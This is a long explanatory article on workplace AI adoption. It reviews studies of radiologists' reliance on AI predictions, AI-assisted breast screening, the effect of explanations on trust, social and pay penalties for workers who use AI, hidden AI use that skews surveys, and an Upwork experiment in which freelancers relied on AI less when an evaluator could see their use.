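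Agarwal and colleagues trace this to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. On its own, that prediction suggests a slightly higher risk than average. But if the AI usually gives about 50% to X-rays that look as suspicious to the radiologist as this one does, 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise it. In cases where the researchers expected this mistake to push radiologists the wrong way, seeing the AI's prediction increased their average error by about 4 percentage points.

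For most patients, therefore, it was best to leave the diagnosis either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone in other fields too. But the radiologists differed a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work showing that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more, while experience did not reliably predict who would gain. To decide how much weight to give an AI, people have to judge their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

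The AI in this experiment gave only probabilities, without showing which features of the X-ray they were based on. A good explanation might have reduced the second mistake, though the experiment did not test this. If the AI had marked the shadow its prediction was based on, a radiologist who had already taken that shadow into account would have known that the prediction added little.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina describe three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement, with no explanation, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements.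 They did so by taking the time to question each result and compare it with their own reasoning.

### Breast screening with AI built into the procedure

In both of these workplaces, each employee decided what to do with the AI's output. A Swedish breast-screening trial left less of that decision to the individual. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read them, and also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

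| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In a mammography trial, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without causing more false alarms. In an earlier analysis of the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

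The evidence that AI prevented cancers from appearing later is weaker. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 12% fewer such cancers in the following years, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The table's figures also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Because two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had nearly the same number of cancers, some of the extra ones found with AI would probably otherwise have come to light only after the trial, or would never have caused symptoms.

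The trial shows that an organisation can benefit from AI without first persuading each employee to trust it or explaining each prediction. The radiologists still read the images and made the diagnosis, but they did not have to work out which women needed a second reading. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend using the AI's prediction to decide who should handle a case. But the trial compared two whole procedures, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the help with spotting cancers. The two studies also used different AI systems for different diseases, and neither compared AI predictions with and without explanations.

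### Adding an explanation to the same algorithm

The clearest way to test whether an explanation affects use is to keep the algorithm the same and show the explanation to only some people. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, did this with a French robo-adviser, an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend investments. New clients answered questions about their finances and received a recommended risk score from 2 (most of the money in a fund that protects savers from losses) to 10 (all of it in shares). They could accept that score or choose another.

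One study examined 4,645 savings contracts. For about half, the client saw the AI system's recommendation with a bar chart of how heavily income, attitude to risk, the planned length of the investment and other factors had counted. Clients who saw the chart were no more likely to accept the recommendation and did not use the service more. First-time users accepted it more often than returning users, and people on phones more often than people on computers, whether or not they saw the chart.

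The participants were clients choosing how to invest their own savings, so employees might react differently. The chart was also a rather weak explanation, because it showed what mattered for a typical client with the same score, not why a particular client had received a 7 instead of a 5. A more personal explanation might have worked better. But companies often add this sort of chart hoping that people will follow the advice, and here it had no measurable effect.

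In the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, interpretability had no significant effect on trust either. Letting people see how the predictions had turned out did more for trust and accuracy. This makes sense, because users can see from a track record how often a system is right, which they can't learn from an explanation of how it works. An allocator can know exactly how a three-week average works and still not know whether it beats their own judgement. People shown a track record will also see errors, which can put them off, but they can compare those errors with their own.

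Some people do not want an explanation even when it is free. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked 2,512 people online to act as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans. In each pair, an AI had rated one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Before deciding, participants could ask to see the reasons for the ratings, which might have included race or gender. Many chose not to, and they were most likely to skip the explanation when their own bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

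Chan concludes that people sometimes avoid explanations because learning more could make them uncomfortable with a profitable decision. Contrary to the common view, the participants could have seen how the system worked but preferred to follow it without knowing. However, they were not professional loan officers, and a bank employee who might have to answer for a biased decision would have a stronger reason to read the explanation.

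### More reliance and better reliance

Even an explanation that gets people to follow an AI more often may not improve their work. Take the employee in the earlier example who disagreed with the AI on 30 of 100 insurance claims and ended up with 80 right. The first row of the table shows how that employee handled the disagreements, and the other two show what explanations might change:

| | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Claims right in total |
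|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 80 |
| Explanation makes every answer more convincing | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 80 |
| Explanation helps to tell good answers from bad | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 84 |

In the second row, the employee follows the AI on 22 disagreements instead of 14 and gains nothing. A company that measured only how often employees followed the AI would consider those explanations successful, and better than the ones in the third row, which did help.

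*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024) compares decisions made with a black-box model and an interpretable one. It points out that a fair test must account for what people believed beforehand. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether people relied on the model more than the available information justified.

Chatbots can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so there is a particular risk that their explanations will make every answer more convincing. The consultants who chose the wrong brand strategy on GPT-4's advice had plenty of reasoning to read, but it did not alert them to the mistake. People who can see all of a simple model's workings are better at predicting its output, but they may also be worse at noticing when it is badly wrong, apparently because they have too much information to take in.

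An explanation is most likely to improve decisions when the user can check it against information the model lacks. An allocator might overrule a sales forecast because the explanation shows that it leaves out a holiday, which is a real fault, or because it relies on last week's sales, which the allocator only guesses were a fluke. The company can tell these cases apart only by comparing the allocator's decisions with later sales.

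### Reasons to explain AI decisions anyway

An explanation can be worth having even if it does not lead anyone to use a tool. People affected by a decision may be entitled to know the reasons for it. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research centre, describes a 2019 complaint from a woman whose Apple credit card limit was one-twentieth of her husband's. A representative reportedly told her the company was not discriminating and said, "It's just the algorithm." An employee who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot defend it, correct it or even tell whether the customer is right.

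Many professionals must also justify their decisions. A judge has to give reasons for a ruling, and a radiologist has to tell the treating doctor what the X-ray shows. Neither could just say "The AI gave it 90%." Harari and Amir cite studies in which judges and air traffic controllers worried about how AI would affect reliability and responsibility in their work. A professional who will be blamed for a mistake has good reason not to rely on a prediction they cannot defend, even if it is usually right. Higher accuracy would not remove that worry, but a clear rule about who is responsible might.

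Explanations can also help an organisation find faults that individual users would miss or prefer not to see. The loan officers in Chan's experiment had a financial reason to avoid learning about bias. A bank could have auditors whose pay does not depend on repayment read the explanations. They could look across thousands of loans for patterns that no single officer could see.

The difficulty is that a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe how this became a dispute in medicine, where early calls for explainable AI met the objection that it would probably cost accuracy. But a less accurate tool can still give better results if people are readier to use it. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own. A black box is right 90% of the time, but they follow it in only 40% of cases and rely on their own judgement in the rest. An interpretable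 system is right 85% of the time, and they follow it in 80% of cases. Assuming that they do not choose the cases any better with one system than with the other, their overall accuracy would be

Black box: (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 75%) = 81%

Interpretable system: (0.8 × 85%) + (0.2 × 75%) = 83%

The interpretable system leads to higher accuracy, but only because the doctors follow it twice as often. At Tapestry, employees followed the interpretable algorithm less than the black box. If the doctors did the same and followed it in only 30% of cases, their accuracy would be 78%, and the hospital would do better with the black box. A hospital would need to run a trial with its own doctors to know which system to buy.

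## How colleagues and employers judge people who use AI

An employee who is sure that a tool is accurate may still avoid it because of what a manager or colleague might think. The Danish survey did not list this as a reason for not using ChatGPT. Gai, Hou and Tu, of Peking University and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, studied this concern among software engineers at a large Chinese technology company. They looked for a *competence penalty*, a lower rating of a person's ability, for identical work, when others think the person used AI.

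### An assistant that most engineers never tried

In 2024 the company gave 28,698 full-time engineers its own coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot. Çıtak (2025) reports in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* that it was preinstalled on every company device and started with one click. The company promoted it widely, and internal tests had shown productivity gains of up to 30%. After a year, 41% of the engineers had used it at least once.

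| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tried it in the first month | 9% | 5% |
| Tried it within 12 months | 43% | 31% |
| Median number of prompts, among those who tried it | 327 | 222 |
| Median lines of AI code copied, among those who tried it | 34 | 15 |

Half of the men who tried the assistant copied no more than 34 lines of its code, which means many of the 41% had hardly used it. Age mattered less than gender. Engineers aged 32 or over were only 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to have tried it than younger engineers, and Briefly's *What's really stopping workers from using AI isn't what you think* gives a figure of 39% for those over 40.

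These figures come from computer records, so they do not depend on what engineers remembered or were willing to admit. The records show who used the assistant but not why. In *‘Competence penalty’*, the researchers told HR Reporter that differences in access, skills, policy or job function could not explain the gaps. Women at the company said they had no objection to the tool and thought it made them more productive, yet many did not use it.

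### Engineers who rated identical code

To find out whether using AI harms an engineer's reputation, the researchers asked 1,026 engineers, half of them women, to review the same short piece of Python code. The researchers randomly varied whether its supposed author was a man or a woman, and whether the author had used AI.

Reviewers who read that a programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower, according to *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025). The average rating was 6.18 on an 11-point scale, down from 6.80, while ratings of the code itself hardly changed (7.02 and 6.90). Because reviewers were randomly assigned, the mention of AI caused the difference in competence ratings.

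Çıtak gives the fall in competence ratings for different authors and reviewers:

| | Fall when the author had used AI |
|---|---|
| Male author | 0.41 points |
| Female author | 0.83 points |
| Reviewer who used AI | no significant change |
| Reviewer who did not use AI | 0.90 points |
| Male reviewer who did not use AI, female author | 1.79 points |

Gai told HR Reporter that men faced no penalty, but in these figures their penalty is about half as large as women's. The evidence that women were penalized more is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. If the four groups were the same size, the 0.42-point difference between men's and women's penalties has a margin of error of about half a point. Reviewers also rated women lower than men overall, and credited women with 35% of the contribution to AI-assisted work, against 40% for men.

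Acar and colleagues also report that the penalty was more severe for older workers. According to Çıtak, however, the experiment varied only the author's gender, and the results about age come from a separate survey. The researchers also did not randomly assign reviewers to use AI, so using it may have made some of them more lenient, or lenient people may have started using it sooner.

### Whether fear of judgement explains non-use

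A penalty can keep people from using AI only if they expect it. In a survey, 919 engineers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a manager who knew they used AI for coding would think less of their ability. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4. The relationship was about as strong when the researchers accounted for how hard engineers thought AI was to learn and how much they enjoyed their work.

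This is only a correlation, and engineers who had avoided AI for some other reason may have been more likely to believe that managers disapproved of it. Most engineers also expected little harm, with average answers of 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men, close to the bottom of the scale.

This difference can explain little of the gender gap. Each extra point on the scale went with 24% lower odds of adopting AI, so an engineer with a 61% chance of adopting it would have a 54% chance after moving up one point. Women and men differed by about a fifth of a point, which would lower the chance by one or two percentage points, while the gap in the company's records was 12 points. Some engineers may have understated their fear in a survey about their own employer, but on these figures it was a serious obstacle for a minority and a small one for most. Even among those who expected almost no penalty,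 39% had not adopted AI.

### Four experiments on expected and actual judgements

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found a similar penalty among other people, which makes it less likely that the result reflects one company's unusual culture. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, they ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants and recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

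Reif and colleagues first asked 497 people to imagine doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary data dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

Another 1,215 people then read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the employees helped by AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The 384 descriptions varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and none of these changed the result. The lack of a gender effect conflicts with the Chinese findings about women. This may be because the code reviewers worked in a field where people often question women's ability, while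 Reif's participants judged employees in many occupations.

People who only give ratings have nothing at stake, so the researchers next tested whether people would act on their judgments. They had 801 people complete a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers believed that their own pay depended on how well the candidate did, so they had a reason to pick the better worker over the more likeable one. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

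In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual work, such as writing notes by hand, or digital work, such as sending personalised emails. People who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think that AI users were lazy, and so a poor fit for the job, especially if the work was manual. For digital work the penalty disappeared, and participants rated AI users as slightly more suitable than other candidates. An employee who uses AI for something it is plainly good at may therefore face no penalty.

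All of these participants were online volunteers forming a first impression of a stranger. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who already knew each other. A manager who has watched someone work hard for ten years has much better evidence of their diligence than one sentence about the software they use.

### Trust after disclosure

In those experiments, the researchers told participants which workers had used AI, but in an office, workers often have to decide whether to say so. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments on disclosure with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The effect was slightly weaker among participants who liked technology.

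In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when they worded the disclosure differently, when it was compulsory instead of voluntary, and when people already knew about the AI.

Schilke and Reimann give the example of a human resources manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The tool may have made her faster and more objective, but her colleagues may feel that she avoided a judgement she should have made herself. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), reports written interviews about such cases, followed by an experiment with described situations. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed to the job, and the work less authentically theirs. Schilke and Reimann argue that each of these impressions leads to the next and that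 together they lower trust. However, their experiment randomly varied only the disclosure, so it is stronger evidence that disclosure worsened all three impressions than that each led to the next.

Staying silent has its own risk. Trust fell furthest when a person had used AI without saying so and someone else revealed it.

### Lower pay and destroyed bonuses

A loss of trust can also cost a worker money. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 people decided how much to pay workers. Participants consistently paid less to workers who had used AI, both in hypothetical cases and when paying gig workers real money. The reduction appeared across different tasks, kinds of employment and forms of payment, and was not explained by how good participants thought the work was.

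Participants paid less because they thought AI users had put in less effort and contributed less of the main idea. Workers who did the central creative part of a task themselves recovered most of the lost pay. A designer who sketches a logo and uses AI to prepare the files should therefore lose much less than one who asks AI for the logo. The penalty was also smaller where an employment contract ruled out pay cuts. A freelancer who negotiates a price for every job is more exposed to this penalty than an employee on a fixed salary, although a manager can still hold back the employee's bonus or promotion.

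Some people will pay to punish an AI user. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had participants count small pictures in a grid, such as frogs among pieces of broccoli, for a £1 bonus. Some could look up the right answers, which came from Google's Gemini. The researchers then gave 491 other people in Britain 40p each, which they could keep or spend some of to destroy the bonuses of participants who had answered everything correctly. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and the spender gained nothing.

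Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for all five grids, and less when the person had used it for fewer. Some people in such games destroy money for no obvious reason, so AI use did not cause all of the 36%. The steady rise in destruction as AI use increased is better evidence of a penalty. The task was also an extreme case, because counting frogs served only to make people work for a bonus. An employer who needs the work itself has less reason to object to a shortcut.

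Colleagues may withhold help as well as money from people who use AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people gave less help to coworkers who worked with AI because they saw those coworkers as dependent on it.

### Disclosing, hiding or not using

A worker with access to AI has three options: use it openly, use it secretly, or do without. Suppose that AI saves a worker 3 hours a week. The worker would give up 4 hours a week to avoid the harm that disclosure does to their reputation, and 8 hours to avoid the greater harm of being found out. If *q* is the chance of being found out, the value of each option in hours is

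Disclose: 3 − 4 = −1

Hide: 3 − 8*q*

Do without: 0

The best choice depends on how likely discovery is and how harshly colleagues treat disclosure:

| Situation | Disclose | Hide | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of being found out | −1 | **+1.4** | 0 |
| 45% chance of being found out | −1 | −0.6 | **0** |
| 20% chance, but disclosure costs only 1 hour | **+2** | +1.4 | 0 |

Schilke and Reimann suggest that a strict disclosure rule, enforced with software that detects AI text, could persuade people to comply. But the worker in the second row would stop using AI instead, because hiding it would be too risky and the harm from disclosing it would still outweigh the tool's benefit. Enforcement leads to disclosure only when workers gain more from the tool than they lose by disclosing that they use it. The worker in the third row discloses without any enforcement, because colleagues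 mind less.

Gai objects to compulsory disclosure for similar reasons. She told HR Reporter that the groups who expect the harshest judgement might stop using AI or lie about how much they use it. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre told the magazine that people should keep disclosing for now, because there is little guidance on what else to do. A client who relies on a legal memo has a legitimate interest in knowing that a chatbot found the cases.

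Avoiding AI does not fully protect a worker either. Each of Niszczota and Grützner's participants made decisions about some people whose actual AI use they knew and others whose use they knew only from the person's own report. Participants destroyed more of the bonus of someone who *said* they had not used AI than of someone known not to have used it, presumably because they suspected a lie. But people who reported heavy use lost less than people known to have used AI heavily, perhaps because participants gave them a little credit for honesty.

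Some software now discloses AI use by default. When Claude Code and other coding agents submit a change to a program, they add a line to its description naming the AI as a co-author. A programmer who wants to hide the AI's part has to remove that line.

### Why hidden use distorts surveys

If workers hide their use of AI from colleagues, they may also hide it from researchers. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested this in *Underreporting of AI use*, after noticing that surveys of similar people gave estimates of AI use up to 40 percentage points apart. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but their answers about peers implied that about 90% did. The students mostly said that they used it no more than one day a week and that their peers used it four or five days.

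If the students were typical and knew their peers' habits, the two figures should have been about the same. The researchers showed the results to a second group of students and asked what could explain the difference. *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, from the University of Chicago, reports that this group mostly mentioned shame and the worry that others would doubt their ability. Imas told Chicago Booth Review, in *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), that he thought the true figure was close to 90%.

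That estimate may be too high. KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, since one classmate with ChatGPT open is easier to notice than ten reading a book. The second group of students could also only guess at the reason. Only records of what people did on their computers could settle the question.

Students also have more reason to hide AI use than most employees, since many of their teachers forbid it. Imas expects the bias to reverse in companies that want their staff to use AI, where people who avoid it may claim to use it more than they do. A national survey includes workplaces where people may hide their AI use and others where they may exaggerate it, so its total could be too low or too high.

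Surveys can also show a false gap between groups when one group hides its AI use more than the other. Suppose that 60% of the men and 60% of the women in an office use AI, but 10% of all the men and 20% of all the women use it and deny it. A survey would find that 50% of men and 40% of women use it. The 16-point gap among Danish workers was self-reported, so some of it could be a difference in reporting. The 12-point gap among Chinese engineers came from computer records, so reluctance to answer a survey honestly cannot explain it.

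Managers who try to measure the benefits of AI have the same difficulty. If 50 of 100 employees use AI and write 12 reports a month, while the other 50 write 10, the true gain is 20%. But if 20 of the users don't disclose their use, their manager sees 30 users writing 12 reports each and 70 supposed non-users averaging 10.6, and would calculate a gain of about 13%.

### What colleagues do not learn

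Employees often learn a tool from coworkers who know which requests work for the company's own forms and which produce nonsense. Someone who hides their AI use cannot pass this on. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and colleagues suggest that the social penalty for using AI may discourage people from sharing good methods as well as from disclosing their use.

Non-users were the harshest judges of AI users in both the code-rating and the hiring experiments, so AI users have the most reason to hide their use from them. Non-users may then hear about AI only when it fails conspicuously, and assume that colleagues' good results were produced without it. They are probably also the people who would learn most from hearing how those results were produced.

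Hiding AI use also makes mistakes harder to catch. A colleague who knows that a chatbot drafted a contract can check whether the clauses it cites exist, but one who thinks an experienced lawyer wrote it will probably look for different mistakes.

### When it is reasonable to think less of an AI user

People may be right to judge AI users differently. Good work is evidence of skill only if an unskilled person would have found it hard to produce. Reif and colleagues note that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, which makes it harder to tell where a good result came from.

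Suppose that half of the engineers at a company are highly skilled. Without AI, they write good code 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time. With AI the figures are 90% and 80%. The table shows how likely it is that an engineer is highly skilled, given one piece of their code:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The code is good | 67% | 53% |
| The code is poor | 25% | 33% |

Code reveals less about its author when AI helped write it. A reviewer who sees good code should therefore think less highly of its author after learning that AI helped, even though the code is the same and the reviewer has nothing against AI. For this reason, the 9% fall in competence ratings is not proof of prejudice by itself. But when the code is poor, learning that AI helped should slightly raise the reviewer's opinion of the author, so this reasoning does not explain why a reviewer would mark AI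 users down whatever the quality of their work.

The reviewer might also think that weaker workers are more likely to use AI. Among the support agents and consultants, weaker workers did have more to gain from it. However, Danish chatbot users earned more than similar non-users even before ChatGPT existed, which does not suggest that AI attracts the least able people.

Several results are hard to explain as fair inferences about people's skill. Reif's participants judged people who had help from AI more harshly than people who had other help, even though help from a colleague also hides how much a person could have done alone. The engineers who used AI had the best idea of how much skill it still requires, and they did not judge other users less favorably at all, although they may have been defending their own habits. Proofreading requires little of the skill for which most professionals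 are hired, but trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people had used AI only to proofread, as Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) note in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*.

Whether the inference is useful depends on what the employer is trying to find out. A company choosing someone to repair its systems when the AI fails should care what that person can do alone, while a client buying a finished translation should mainly care whether it is accurate. But in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), evaluators could rank a worker who had relied less on AI above one who was 10 percentage points more accurate.

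For some tasks, people value the effort as well as the result. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised the use of AI for social tasks much more than for writing code or organising a schedule. A manager who has a chatbot write a condolence letter saves time, but the recipient expects the manager to have spent time on it. An employee can reasonably avoid AI for such a letter and use it for the monthly budget.

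### Whether the penalty is fading

Because non-users give the harshest judgements, the penalty might shrink as more people use AI. In the code-rating experiment, non-users deducted 0.90 points and users deducted almost nothing. If those figures held, the average penalty would be about 0.54 points in a company where 60% of reviewers were non-users, and about 0.09 points where 10% were.

This assumes that using AI makes people more tolerant of others who use it. If more tolerant people are instead the first to use AI, later users may keep their low opinion of AI users even after they start using it themselves. Researchers could test this at a company where nearly everyone uses AI.

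Butler and colleagues ran an experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025 with 447 software engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, most of them with deliberate bugs. Above the code, the researchers placed a short message stating, at random, either that AI had helped to write it or that it had not. They also varied whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

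Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The estimated penalty was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.13 to an advantage of 0.06. On the same scale, the penalty at the Chinese company was about 0.28, well outside that range. However, reviewers rated the same code as less readable, less secure and of lower quality when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, so the experiment could detect an unfair judgement.

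The result would mean little if most reviewers overlooked the sentence about AI, and Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had seen it. At least some noticed it. Among reviewers who left written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the message said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not. If fewer than about 46% of reviewers noticed the sentence, those who missed it could have diluted a penalty as large as the Chinese one enough to hide it. The author's rank was easier to see, since it appeared next to a name and picture at the top of the page.

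Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may view them unusually favourably. They rated their comfort with managers and colleagues knowing that they used AI at about 6 on a 7-point scale. Still, they responded much like the AI users at the Chinese company and the managers who used AI in Reif's hiring experiment. Together, these results make it likely that the penalty is small where colleagues use AI for the same work.

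The penalty may last longer outside such workplaces. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty came mainly from older people slow to accept the technology.

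Schilke and Reimann think it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade. Imas expects the shame to be fairly short-lived, and compares AI to the calculator, which students use without embarrassment because everyone knows when it is allowed. Even if most of an office becomes relaxed about AI, an employee whose manager rarely or never uses it may have good reason to keep quiet about using a chatbot. Going by Gallup's figures for August 2026, 47% of American employees did not use AI at work even a few times a year.

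## Freelancers who used AI less when an evaluator could see it

Engineers at the Chinese company who expected managers to think less of them for using AI were less likely to use it, but that correlation doesn't show whether the worry itself changed their behaviour. Testing this requires varying who can see a worker's AI use while keeping everything else the same. David Almog of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management did this with 450 American freelancers in an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He designed it to measure the effect of *image concerns*, which are people's worries about how their behaviour makes them look to others.

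### Sorting blurred images with an AI's help

In July 2025, Almog advertised a half-hour job on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, under the company name BuildingAI. Everyone he hired had done similar work on the site, such as data labelling or data entry. The job paid $10, and he promised in the advertisement that top performers could repeat it for $20. One worker later withdrew their data, leaving 449 workers.

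Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After classifying each image, the worker saw an AI's answer. If the two answers matched, the worker went on to the next image. If they differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third. Because workers answered first, Almog could count how often they switched.

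The AI was VGG-19, an image classifier much simpler than a chatbot. Workers learned that it was right 85% of the time, and that it could do well on images people found hard but sometimes miss ones that looked easy. Almog included this warning so that one mistake on an easy-looking image would not put workers off the AI, as errors had done to forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

### What the evaluator saw

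A human resources specialist, also hired on Upwork, later gave every worker a score from 0 to 100. Almog assigned workers at random to three groups and told each group beforehand what the specialist would see:

| Group | What the specialist saw | What else workers read |
|---|---|---|
| Private (150 workers) | The percentage of final answers that were correct | – |
| Public (150) | The same percentage, and how often the worker changed an answer after seeing the AI's | – |
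| Public with information (149) | The same as for the Public group | The specialist knew that all candidates had passed a careful screening and had good records on Upwork |

The specialist did not see the workers' names. All three groups also read that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. Workers therefore had no reason to think the company wanted someone who could manage without the AI.

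Almog also told workers that 30% of them would get a second job. Without a fixed share, some might have avoided the AI for fear of showing that the company no longer needed people. A worker's chance of an offer rose with their score, from 22% in the lowest tenth of each group to 40% in the highest. Workers did not know these figures, but they could reasonably assume a good score would help. Of the 140 workers offered a second job, 135 accepted, so most of them evidently wanted the extra work.

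### Fewer switches and more mistakes

| | Private | Public | Public with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Switched, only images on which they disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

The two Public groups together switched on 26.2% of images and got 76.4% right. A worker with 50 images would make about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy runs from about 1 to 4 percentage points. Workers were assigned at random, and the groups differed only in what the specialist would see or know, so visibility caused the fall.

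The results do not support the idea that workers in the Public groups relied on the AI less because they were choosing more carefully. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, although that difference could be chance, and those answers were no better. They also did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog tested this by taking the Private group's results and randomly cancelling 14% of the switches to the AI's recommendation. The improvement that workers got from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points in the Public groups.

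The effect was similar for men and women, for workers with more and less experience, and from the first ten images to the last. The similarity between men and women does not contradict the finding that code reviewers were harsher on women who used AI. The specialist did not know the workers' gender, so women had no more reason to worry than men did.

Almog had expected the reassurance about workers' records to reduce the effect, but it made no difference. Many workers said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. The reassurance was also rather weak, because a good record on Upwork is little evidence that someone can judge blurred images well.

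### Under-reliance when nobody was watching

Workers in the Private group would have scored 85% if they had copied every one of the AI's answers. They scored 79.1%, although the specialist could not see how often they switched and would judge them on accuracy alone. Visibility lowered the other groups' scores by a further 2.7 points, just under a third of their 8.6-point gap with the AI.

Most of the shortfall therefore had some other cause. The workers may have been overconfident in their own answers, like many of the forecasters, or given the AI's answers too little weight, like the radiologists. An employer who hid every worker's AI use from evaluators could expect to recover less than half of the loss from under-reliance.

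No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, which were 85% correct, but 24.7% of workers in the Private group and 18.5% in the Public groups beat the AI with their final answers. They did this by using the AI well, keeping some of their own correct answers where it was wrong.

### What workers feared their AI use would signal

After finishing the images, workers chose one of three sentences for the company to include in public feedback on their Upwork profile. Those in the Public groups learned that the feedback would also state whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Almog reminded them that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the right sentence could ease that concern. Their choices therefore indicate which bad impression they most wanted to correct.

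| Sentence praised the worker's | Private | Both Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in their own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share choosing confidence more than doubled, while the shares choosing the other two traits fell. Almog concludes that workers feared heavy AI use would make them look unsure of their own judgement. A questionnaire of 283 workers, which asked how important it was to signal each trait to employers, gave a similar result. The workers put effort first and confidence last for work in general, but reversed the order for work with AI.

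People in Reif and colleagues' experiments mainly expected others to think them lazy or incompetent. The design of the Upwork job may explain the difference. Workers had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so switching to the AI's answer saved them no effort and would not obviously look lazy. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a report does save effort and may worry more about seeming lazy.

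The evidence about confidence is weaker than the evidence that visibility reduced reliance on AI. Almog reminded workers that heavy AI use could look bad, and he gave them only three sentences to choose from, based on an earlier survey. Confidence grew most in importance when AI use became visible, but it was not most workers' main concern, and nearly half of those in the Public groups still chose effort.

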